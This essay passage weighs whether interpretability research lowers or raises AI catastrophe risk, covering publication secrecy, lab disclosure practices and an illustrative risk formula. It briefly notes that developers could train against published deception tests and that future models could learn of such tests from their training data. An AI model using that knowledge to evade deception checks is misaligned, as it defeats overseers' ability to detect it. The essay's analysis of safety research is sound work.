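Anthropic released the training code in May 2026, along with finished versions for several open models. This looks reasonable under Hobbhahn and Chan's framework, because the tools mainly help with detection and are still far from explaining everything. Their output sometimes contains made-up details, and they generate hundreds of tokens for every activation list, which takes too much compute to do across a whole training run. The decision to release would be harder if the tools were accurate and needed little compute.

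Hobbhahn and Chan raise another problem, which applies even to tools that don't also advance capabilities. Developers could train against any published test for deception, and future models could read about the test, since filters are unlikely to remove every mention of it from their training data. Hobbhahn and Chan therefore suggest holding back some evaluations. Researchers can still publish how a type of test works without releasing the exact examples in it.

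### A private network across organisations

Soares wants a network of researchers from different organisations who share their findings freely with one another and promise not to use them to advance capabilities. In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, Soares accepts that secrecy slows research and that the field still needed to grow in 2023. The proposal is mainly for insights that could significantly improve the strongest models. Soares also thinks it is much more important to stop people publishing direct capabilities research.

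A commenter under the essay suggests how this might work. Members would sign non-disclosure agreements or give their word, someone would keep a central list of trusted people and organisations, and discussions might take place on a forum outside the public internet. Lucius wants researchers to set up arrangements like these early, because otherwise they may have to build them near the end, when they have the least time.

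The promise would be hard to enforce. Many of the best interpretability researchers work for companies that also build leading models, and people disagree about how much this affects their research. One commenter on Hobbhahn and Chan's post guesses that Anthropic's interpretability team feels pressure to produce work that excites its colleagues, which often means work that improves capabilities. Another thinks the team has almost complete autonomy in choosing its research. Even someone who made the promise sincerely might struggle to hold back a useful idea when their employer asks for help with the next model.

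The network would also mainly attract people who already worry about capabilities. Everyone else could keep publishing, and the fastest progress might come from teams that think alignment will take care of itself. Soares seems aware of the difficulty, and told Hobbhahn and Chan that creating such a community would take "magic coordination powers".

The large companies have a much looser arrangement. In March 2025, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed an agreement through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and some advances in capabilities. The 2025 essay *On closed-door AI safety research* points out that the public description doesn't appear to include alignment techniques, and that it is unclear how binding the agreement is. The companies are also competing to build the most capable models, and people in Soares's network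 would promise not to help with that.

Casper would often avoid the dilemma by not doing research that is too risky to publish. Nanda similarly thinks that choosing what to research matters more than choosing who sees it. This works only when researchers can predict what a project will find, and someone trying to find a deceptive model could accidentally discover how to train models at a tenth of the cost.

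### What secrecy would cost

How much secrecy slows interpretability research depends partly on what kind of progress the field needs. A commenter under Soares's essay argues that people underestimate this effect when they expect one big insight to solve interpretability. A small group could keep such an insight private without losing much. But tools improve because thousands of people use them, complain about them and fix small faults. This happened with early cars and with PyTorch, the free software many researchers use to build neural networks. Ten successive 10% improvements make a tool about 2.6 times as good, and a small group might never find most of them.

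The commenter would accept capabilities arriving six months sooner if most developers could then easily look inside their models and did so. In the invented example above, this implies that a trusted group would achieve much less than 40% of the alignment gain. That seems plausible for software, but less plausible for a theoretical discovery that a few experts could develop by themselves.

Secrecy would also make it harder to recruit people. Students can't learn from results they can't see, and academics need publications to get jobs and funding. Another commenter, who teaches at the University of Melbourne, has colleagues who publish many conference papers that alignment researchers might call capabilities work. If these colleagues moved to interpretability, they would probably choose topics that helped with both capabilities and safety. The commenter still counts this as progress, because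 otherwise they would continue their current work.

Someone else in the same discussion calls prestige from capabilities researchers "a poisoned well", since they will give most of it to the work that helps them most. A field that grew through this prestige might become less useful for safety. But capabilities researchers far outnumbered interpretability researchers in 2023, so a given number of recruits would make a much bigger difference to interpretability than to capabilities.

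Outsiders also need access to results to correct them. Barez and colleagues describe studies of small networks that had learned operations from group theory, a branch of algebra. In 2023, one team proposed an explanation of how the networks worked. In 2024, a second team argued that this explanation was incomplete and offered another, and in 2025 a third showed that both were incomplete. The analyses were careful and the networks were tiny, but it still took three teams to reach the current explanation. A company that keeps its analysis of a large model private has to find such mistakes by itself, perhaps while under pressure to release the model.

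### Does dual use justify restrictions?

In their November 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues accept that interpretability is dual-use, meaning that both defenders and attackers can use the same methods. They see this as a reason to deploy and evaluate the methods carefully, but not as "a justification for restricting interpretability research itself". They argue that a better understanding of complex systems has often strengthened both attack and defence, and that open research lets people find failures that might otherwise stay hidden.

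They accept some secrecy. They want researchers to weigh the harm before publishing a detailed analysis of safety-critical behaviour, and to withhold it if necessary. Anyone who finds a flaw in a deployed model should work with the developer to fix it before releasing the details. Developers should combine several kinds of safeguard and test them against attackers who know exactly how the safeguards work. A safeguard that passes this test doesn't depend on secrecy, so publishing research about it does less harm.

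This is a good answer to the worry about attackers, but a weaker one to Soares. A developer can fix a flaw before the details come out, but there is no flaw to fix when a discovery makes every company's next model cheaper to train. The two sides may disagree about fewer results than it seems, since Soares wants to restrict only insights with large effects on capabilities, and most interpretability papers contain none.

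### What the leading laboratories publish and withhold

Anthropic's stated policy resembles Hobbhahn and Chan's framework. According to *Core views on AI safety* (2023), the company generally doesn't publish capabilities research because it doesn't want to speed up progress. It puts mechanistic interpretability in a separate category, "alignment science". But the capabilities category includes any research that makes language models more efficient. An interpretability finding that did this would fit both categories, and Anthropic doesn't explain in the document which rule would apply.

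According to *On closed-door AI safety research*, an Anthropic employee said in late 2023 that the company published safety research even when this hurt it commercially, though it didn't publish everything. A senior researcher there said more recently that staff were "generally very free to publish things", but that writing up results takes time. Anthropic now has another reason to publish. Lindsey sees a growing need to explain the causes of misaligned behaviour to the public, and the company's long reports on the break-ins do this in detail. But METR's reviewers noted that Anthropic left some unflattering examples out of its public risk report.

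Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) announced what the company believes is the largest open release of interpretability tools by any AI laboratory. The tools cover every size of Gemma 3, a family of open models with up to 27 billion parameters, and the company trained more than a trillion parameters to produce them. Gemma is much smaller than the company's leading Gemini models, but DeepMind has published some interpretability work on Gemini too. Conmy, one of its research engineers, lists a 2026 paper on building "production-ready" probes for Gemini.

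DeepMind's rules for publishing other research have become stricter. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that the company delayed "strategic" papers on generative AI by six months and often required researchers to convince several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) reports that one researcher could not imagine the company releasing the transformer papers today. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that, according to former researchers, DeepMind also held back work that showed Google's own models performing less well and work that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's. None of these reports is specifically about interpretability, but DeepMind could plausibly also resist publishing a tool that exposed an embarrassing fault in Gemini.

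Accounts of how much safety research OpenAI publishes seem to conflict. Calvin French-Owen, a former employee, wrote in July 2025 that most of its safety work goes unpublished. Leo Gao, a researcher there, said that most of its research relevant to existential risk does get published. Both could be right, because French-Owen was describing safety work that concentrates on practical problems such as hate speech and abuse. But another former employee, Steven Adler, recalled pushback against publishing research that drew attention to existential risk, and Gao conceded that other people at the company might feel more pressure than Gao did.

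*On closed-door AI safety research* uses the term "safety hoarding" for withholding safety research for commercial gain. A company might want a reputation as the only safe developer, or not want to publicise a problem it hasn't solved. The essay compares this with self-driving cars, where a 2025 study found that companies treated safety knowledge as a competitive advantage. Many results probably go unpublished for more ordinary reasons, such as a lack of time. Arguments like Soares's create a difficulty because a company that wants to protect its profits can give the same reason for secrecy as one that wants to protect the public.

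Newer AI companies often publish little. *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文* (许, 2026), a Chinese news article, reports that John Ioannidis of Stanford and colleagues looked at 317 private AI companies that had been worth more than $1 billion and found that more than half had never led a scientific paper or preprint. The count excludes blog posts and technical reports, where much interpretability research appears. Avijit Ghosh, of the model-sharing company Hugging Face, says in the article that the format matters less than whether a company releases enough code, data or weights for others to check its results. By that standard, Anthropic's release of its autoencoder code matters more than many formal papers.

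Outside evaluators could fill some of the gaps by examining what companies won't publish. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators can make public, out of concern that the findings could reveal trade secrets. A company with a veto like the one Anthropic had over METR's review might use it to remove a real trade secret or the most alarming result in the report, and readers couldn't tell which.

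## When does interpretability lower the risk, and when does it raise it?

The earlier formula gave the risk that people remove by detecting dangerous models and responding to them. Interpretability research can also add risk, mainly by bringing powerful AI forward and by leading people to trust models that have passed a weak inspection. Subtracting these two harms gives

net reduction = (*p* × *c* × *t* × *r*) − (months of acceleration × added risk per month) − harm from false assurance

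In the earlier example, dangerous models created a 5% chance of catastrophe, and the inspection detected models that accounted for 3 of those 5 percentage points. Suppose the research also brings powerful AI forward by three months, each lost month adds 0.3 points of risk, and false assurance adds another 0.5 points. These harms total 1.4 points, regardless of how people respond to a detection.

| Response rate | Risk removed | Risk from acceleration | Risk from false assurance | Net reduction |
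|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2.4 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 47% | 1.4 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 20% | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.5 | −0.8 |

The overall risk falls from 5% to 4% if the response rate is 80%, and rises to 5.8% if it is 20%. The break-even rate, at which the risk stays at 5%, is about 47%, but this is only an illustration because nobody has measured any of the inputs. Still, two people who agree about how good the tools are could disagree about whether the research lowers the risk, just because they expect different response rates.

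Two responses from the earlier table fall on either side of the break-even response rate. If a developer withholds a dangerous model but a rival releases an equally dangerous one 70% of the time, the response rate is 30% and the research raises the risk by 0.5 points. If the developer instead halves the danger by limiting what the model can do, the research lowers the risk by 0.1 points.

### What the formula leaves out

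Detection is the only benefit in the formula, but interpretability might also help by giving developers a better understanding of how models work, or by producing evidence that persuades a government to act. The formula leaves out some harms, such as attackers using the findings to disable safeguards. It also leaves out what the researchers could have done instead. A net reduction of 1.0 point is a poor result if the same people could have reduced the risk by 2 points through other safety work.

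The inputs also affect one another. Hobbhahn and Chan think it likely that a tool's potential to improve capabilities is proportional to its usefulness for alignment. Suppose the tools become 50% better, so that detection rises from 60% to 90% and acceleration from 3 months to 4.5. At a response rate of 80%, the net reduction in risk grows from 1.0 to 1.75 points. At 20%, the net harm grows from 0.8 to 0.95 points. If the two effects really are proportional, better tools won't make the research reduce risk on net when people rarely act on its warnings.

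Similarly, people who trust a tool are more likely to act on its alarms, which raises *r*, but also more likely to relax after a clean result, which increases the harm from false assurance.

A field can also raise the risk overall even if nearly all of its projects lower it. In the example with a 20% response rate, suppose the field consists of 100 projects that contribute equally to detection and false assurance, but one project causes all the acceleration. Each of the other 99 then lowers the risk by a thousandth of a point, while the field as a whole raises it by 0.8 points. A researcher who looked at a few typical projects would conclude that the field was harmless.

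Hobbhahn and Chan expect the benefits, as well as the harms, to be similarly uneven. For example, they say a breakthrough on superposition could make models much easier to understand and might also cut the computation transformers need by a factor of ten. They think a method that only separates the overlapping patterns would be less dangerous than a fundamental insight into how transformers work, because it is less likely to improve capabilities.

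The effect of one person joining or leaving the field also depends on whether someone else would do the same work. Convergence Analysis, a research group that studies existential risks, writes in *The risk-reward tradeoff of interpretability research* that if safety-minded researchers left, commercial researchers might continue with less caution and more publicity. But the group suspects that commercial researchers greatly outnumber safety-minded ones, so those who left might change interpretability very little and do a lot of good elsewhere.

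### Why the order of discoveries matters

The acceleration term concerns timing, as does differential technological development. *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (Nielsen, 2024) describes the latter as the idea that humanity should hold back dangerous technologies and speed up those that improve safety, and traces the phrase to a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Differential technology development preprint on the concept*, by Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, aims to bring the idea to a wider audience and work out where people could realistically apply it.

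Interpretability is a difficult case because the same finding can both lower and raise the risk. Researchers sometimes argue that their work is good on balance because it advances alignment more than capabilities. Soares rejected this argument in *A note about differential technological development* (2022), saying that some alignment research takes a fixed number of years however many people work on it.

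Soares illustrates this with a toy model in which it takes 1,000 person-years of research to align an AI with general abilities. Of these, 900 divide into five-year pieces that many people can work on at the same time. The other 100 consist of four lines of work that take 25 years each, because every step depends on the one before. If the AI is 26 years away, there is just enough time. If a project instantly completes all 900 person-years, or 90% of the work, but brings the AI two years closer, the four long lines will end a year too late.

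In this model, the first year of acceleration does no harm, but the second is fatal. A constant 0.3 points per month therefore makes sense only as an average, for someone who doesn't know how much time there is to spare. If the AI is only five years away, the 25-year lines can't finish in time anyway, so losing a few months does no harm, and people need some other route to safety.

Soares expects research to be easier to divide up the closer it is to observing existing systems. His clearest example in the note is many people using transparency tools to study an artificial mind. Work that needs new concepts takes longer and may even need a new generation of researchers who grew up with a half-finished theory. Interpretability includes both kinds of work. A commenter on the note suggests that learning to interpret transformers may have been slow, sequential work, whereas cataloguing thousands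 of features is easy to divide up.

Other commenters doubt that alignment needs a complete theory. A rough craft might be enough to align AI at about the human level, which could then help people improve the craft before anyone built a stronger system. On this view, the 25-year lines may not exist.

Capabilities research may have bottlenecks of its own. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* points out that doubling the number of researchers need not double progress, because two teams may produce the same result, and the duplicate adds nothing. The gain depends on how far researchers can divide the work into different tasks and combine the results. So an interpretability finding that makes one stage of AI development cheaper might not bring powerful AI any sooner if a different stage limits the overall speed.

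### Conditions for a lower risk

In the worked example, the harms cancel the benefit of removing 1.4 of the 5 points of risk. The research therefore lowers the risk only if *t* × *r*, the share of the danger that people both detect and remove, is greater than 28%.

This requires someone able and willing to respond. Even an inspection that detected every dangerous model would fail if the response rate were below 28%.

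Detection also has to keep working on stronger models. If the detection rate halves to 30%, the response rate has to reach 93% for the research to break even. Stronger models may also be more dangerous, which partly offsets this because there is more danger to detect. If the danger doubles to 10 points as the detection rate halves, the inspection still detects 3 points but misses 7 instead of 2, so false assurance will probably do more harm.

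A commenter under *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* worries that interpretability research may be partly causing this decline. Researchers come to understand a network better, someone uses that understanding to design a larger or more complicated one, and people are soon as confused as before. Each round of research would then advance capabilities without lastingly improving detection.

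The insights also have to favour safety. With the other inputs unchanged, interpretability research can accelerate AI by about six months before it raises the risk overall if the response rate is 80%, but by only about ten days if the rate is 20%. If Potts is right that studying attention has led to many fundamental improvements, the actual acceleration may be well above ten days, though Potts defines interpretability very broadly.

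Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika argue in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* that safety researchers should minimize capability side effects. One check is to test a model on general benchmarks as well as on the safety problem, before and after applying a safety technique. A technique that improves only the safety score probably has little direct effect on capabilities. This test is useful for a new training penalty, but it can't measure how an idea affects later research. The original work on induction heads changed no model's benchmark scores, but it helped other people design new architectures.

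Finally, it helps if careful developers get the insights first. Suppose a finding puts a careful developer three months ahead of its rivals. This lead adds to the acceleration term if the developer uses it to release a stronger model sooner. But the developer could instead investigate a warning while its rivals catch up, which would raise the response rate because it can delay a release without falling behind. Casper, who usually advises against research that is too risky to publish, makes a partial exception for helping more cautious developers compete.

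But a lead based on an idea is hard to keep. Convergence Analysis compares keeping powerful insights within a trusted group to keeping smallpox samples in secure laboratories after the disease was eradicated, though it admits that the analogy is imperfect. Unlike a vial of smallpox, an insight can go with an employee to a new job without anything going missing from the lab.

According to Chris Olah, Anthropic regards no research area as automatically safe to publish. He says the company weighs each release's expected safety benefit against the risk of acceleration, and sends difficult cases to a formal review. Olah thought it would be irresponsible to discuss in detail what the company considers safe, so outsiders can't check how much weight it gives to the benefit and the risk.

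### If powerful AI is coming anyway

Convergence Analysis thinks interpretability becomes more valuable and less dangerous if someone will deploy extremely powerful AI no matter what. People would then need to know what the AI was doing and why, and interpretability's side effects on capabilities might hardly matter. Whether this is right depends on what "no matter what" means.

If the date when powerful AI arrives is fixed, the research can't bring it forward, so the acceleration term disappears. The break-even response rate then falls from 47% to 17%. Even a response rate of 20% gives a net risk reduction of 0.1 points, instead of a net harm of 0.8.

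But "no matter what" could also mean that a developer will deploy a model regardless of what an inspection finds. The acceleration term may still be zero, but the response rate falls because nobody will withhold the model. If that rate drops to 10%, the research raises the risk by 0.2 points. Convergence Analysis's conclusion then holds only if people can repair the model or restrict what it does after deployment.

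A more moderate view is that somebody will eventually build powerful AI, but research affects when. Amodei calls progress in AI inexorable, yet thinks people can change the order in which they build things: "We can't stop the bus, but we can steer it." On this view, an interpretability tool could still make powerful AI arrive sooner. Amodei wants to gain a year or two for interpretability to catch up, so he seems to think that even small changes in timing matter.

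Whether the research raises or lowers the risk also depends on whether an earlier arrival of powerful AI is harmful in itself. Some people think humanity is better placed to handle the transition now than it will be later. Hobbhahn and Chan give a more specific reason, that capabilities built on understanding may be safer than those built by scale and trial and error. If a theory of superposition made transformers both cheaper and easier to read, powerful AI might come sooner but in a form that people could inspect. If each month of acceleration then lowered the risk by 0.1 points, the research would lower it by 0.4 points with three months of acceleration and a response rate of 20%.

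Hobbhahn and Chan doubt that this advantage would last, because other developers would soon modify the readable design by trial and error. In that case, AI would still have arrived early but would no longer be readable.

### Testing the rules of thumb

Several people have tried to turn these considerations into rules that a researcher can apply to a project. Kross proposed four in 2023:

- A project is dangerous if it gives a clearer picture of an AI's thoughts without a reliable way to change them.
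- It is dangerous if it makes powerful models easier or cheaper to train.
- It is less dangerous if developers use it to make a model that people rely on safer, at the cost of some power or generality.
- It is less dangerous if it steers a model or works together with a method that does.

The rule about clearer pictures is too strict, because it assumes people will almost never respond unless they can steer the model. They can also restrict a model without changing its goals, a response that Kross's rule about less powerful models already allows for.

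The rule about cheaper training is right about the direction of the effect, but it isn't enough to determine whether a project lowers the risk. A project that brings powerful AI forward by one month adds 0.3 points of risk. If it also raises detection from 60% to 75%, and people respond to alarms 80% as well as they could, it removes 0.6 points. Kross would call this project dangerous, but it lowers the risk overall.

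Kross is probably too generous to steering. In the post by Hobbhahn and Chan, Nanda expects that using interpretability to improve training on human ratings would boost both capabilities and alignment. Nanda wants people to practise this, partly to find out whether it breaks the tools and makes failures subtler. In the worked example, suppose steering raises the response rate from 50% to 80% but also adds two months of acceleration and cuts detection from 60% to 50%. The net reduction in risk then falls from 0.1 points to zero.

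Convergence Analysis has preferences about what researchers study and who receives the explanation. It considers learning an AI's values much safer than learning its plans, because developers could feed knowledge of the plans back into the AI and make it a better planner. This reasoning is sensible for the acceleration term. Knowing the values also seems more useful to an inspector, since a model with a bad aim could produce many different plans.

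The preference is harder to apply to repair. Wentworth's proposal to retarget a network's search, which Kross considers the most hopeful use of interpretability, starts by locating the part of the network that plans. Kross would therefore very much want a discovery that Convergence Analysis would be wary of. The investigation of Anthropic's break-ins fits neither category, because the main uncertainty was whether the model believed its targets were real, and knowing its values and plans would not have settled that.

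Convergence Analysis also thinks explanations for humans are much safer than explanations for AIs, which could use them to improve themselves. That distinction was fairly clear in 2023, but researchers have since built activation oracles and natural language autoencoders, which produce descriptions that people read but another AI could read just as easily. How much an explanation contributes to acceleration depends on whether a person or an AI acts on it and decides what to change.

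An explanation written for people can also be false. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* warns that a tool that writes such explanations may report that a model was reasoning about being evaluated when the activation contains no such reasoning. The essay calls activation oracles a "learned interface" and distinguishes being useful from understanding the mechanism. A tool that invents explanations could be completely safe by Convergence Analysis's standard and still raise the risk by giving people false assurance.

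The group also advises that niche research, such as Nanda's analysis of a tiny network that does modular arithmetic, is unlikely to improve capabilities. An exhaustive study of a toy network does little to raise or lower the risk, but an equally narrow study of a model that millions of people use could detect a serious danger.

Convergence Analysis is unsure whether research on symbol grounding, which concerns how an AI's internal concepts connect to things in the world, lowers or raises the risk. Better grounding might let people express human values in terms the AI shares, or it might remove an obstacle that currently limits AI. The group considers the research safer if more computing power would remove that obstacle anyway. The same reasoning applies to other research, because a finding accelerates AI only to the extent that the same gain would not have come as soon from another source.

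### The few numbers on record

Very few people have put numbers on these effects. One commenter under Hobbhahn and Chan's post guesses that publication norms like theirs could change the speed of capabilities progress by about 10%. The commenter thinks this could raise or lower the chance of extinction by 0.1 to 1 percentage points, depending on how likely extinction is to begin with. They also consider it reasonable to think the norms hardly matter.

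This guess implies that each month of acceleration adds less risk than in the worked example. If powerful AI is five years away, 10% faster progress brings it forward by about five and a half months, so each month adds between 0.02 and 0.18 points. With the other inputs unchanged, the break-even response rate falls from 47% to roughly 20% to 35%. The conversion depends heavily on the assumption that powerful AI is five years away.

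The sceptic arguing with this commenter doubted that interpretability research would improve capabilities by accident, and thought that restricting publication would probably increase the risk. The two also disagreed about whether any of Olah's interpretability articles would be among the ten readings that good machine learning engineers recommend most. The sceptic put the odds at about four to one against, and the worried commenter wouldn't bet on it at even odds either.

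A commenter on *A note about differential technological development* gives a different estimate, based on the time between people understanding the basic shape of powerful AI and that AI becoming strongly superintelligent. The commenter guesses that each doubling of this interval could be worth 0.5–1% of the future's value. If we loosely treat that as percentage points of risk, cutting the interval from 24 months to 21 would add about 0.1 to 0.2 points, while cutting it from 6 months to 3 would add 0.5 to 1, about five times as much.

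Another commenter replied that the interval would probably be negative, because people will build superintelligence before they understand what it consists of. If so, there is no interval to lengthen, and only a better theory would help.

The closest thing to a poll on whether such research does more good than harm concerns a neighbouring field, the measurement of what language models can do. In 2023 Ajeya Cotra of the funder Open Philanthropy planned to pay for better measurements. Cotra expected the work to bring superhuman AI closer but thought the benefits were larger, because it would show people how fast AI was advancing and let them tie precautions to measured abilities. Of the 47 senior AI safety specialists who received a questionnaire about the plan, 30 answered (Cotra, 2023, *Survey on the acceleration risks of our new RFPs to study LLM capabilities*). Twenty-five were positive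 about it or leaned that way, four had no idea, and one leaned negative. Eleven of the respondents felt torn.

Cotra ran the survey to guard against the unilateralist's curse, the tendency for a harmful action to happen when any one of many people can take it. Suppose ten teams each hold the same harmful finding, and each has a 15% chance of mistakenly judging it safe to publish. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one team publishes is about 80%. Interpretability researchers face the same problem when several groups make the same discovery at about the same time.

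Two of the answers bear directly on interpretability. Oliver Habryka leaned towards supporting Cotra's plan but was less sure whether generic interpretability research was "cost-effective or even net-positive", though Habryka guessed that it was. Soares had no idea what the plan's overall effect would be, and feared that the measurements would give false security, miss the real problems, and leave people with nothing to do if they did find one. These three fears correspond to the harm from false assurance, the detection rate and the response rate. Soares saw no workable plan for reacting when dangerous capabilities appeared, and preferred to start limiting capabilities immediately.

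### Does an unknown sign make the research worth zero?

Even if informed people can't tell whether some research helps or harms, its expected effect may not be zero. Suppose someone gives a 60% chance that people will respond well, so that the research lowers the risk by 1.0 point, and a 40% chance that they will respond badly, so that it raises the risk by 0.8 points. The expected effect is a reduction of 0.28 points. It reaches zero only if the chance of a good response falls to about 44%.

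Research that will probably lower the risk can still raise it on average. For example, a 90% chance of lowering the risk by 0.1 percentage points and a 10% chance of raising it by 2 points average out to an increase of 0.11 points. Interpretability research could plausibly follow this pattern if a few discoveries cause most of the acceleration, as Hobbhahn and Chan expect.

Safety researchers had a version of this dispute after Google DeepMind's team turned to pragmatic interpretability. A critic argued that safety work is reliably good only if it aims at something principled, such as a basic understanding of intelligence. The critic couldn't tell whether most other work, including tests of dangerous capabilities and nearly all governance, helped, did harm or had no effect. A defender of practical work replied that any part of the field has at least a 10% chance of making things worse, but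 that the work as a whole substantially lowers the expected risk.

Some of the disagreement is about how close the world is to success. The defender thinks of the chance of a good outcome as an S-shaped curve. Modest improvements each help noticeably in the middle of the curve but achieve almost nothing near the bottom, where a fundamental advance is needed. But the critic put the chance of doom below 50%, so pessimism can't fully explain the difference. The defender wondered whether the critic instead thinks people can hardly tell which modest steps are improvements, but thought this unlikely.

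The critic considered only two areas reliably good, ambitious mechanistic interpretability and the theory of how rational agents work. Kross and Soares worry about much the same research because it could yield the deepest insights. Both judgements could be right if understanding is essential to alignment and is also the most likely source of large capability gains. The expected value of the research would then depend on whether it was used first for alignment or for capabilities.

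Other researchers consider the worry misplaced. One contributor to Hobbhahn and Chan's post, who gave only the name Richard, thinks publishing almost all mechanistic interpretability is clearly good, and suspects that objections come more from moral rules than from estimates of the effects. Nanda calls "do no harm" an unrealistically high standard for a field that needs to grow. Casper, by contrast, would prefer work whose benefits are more certain. A researcher who accepts the expected-value argument can still take Casper's advice, because if two projects have the same expected effect, the one less likely to cause a large acceleration is easier to stop or correct if the estimate is wrong.
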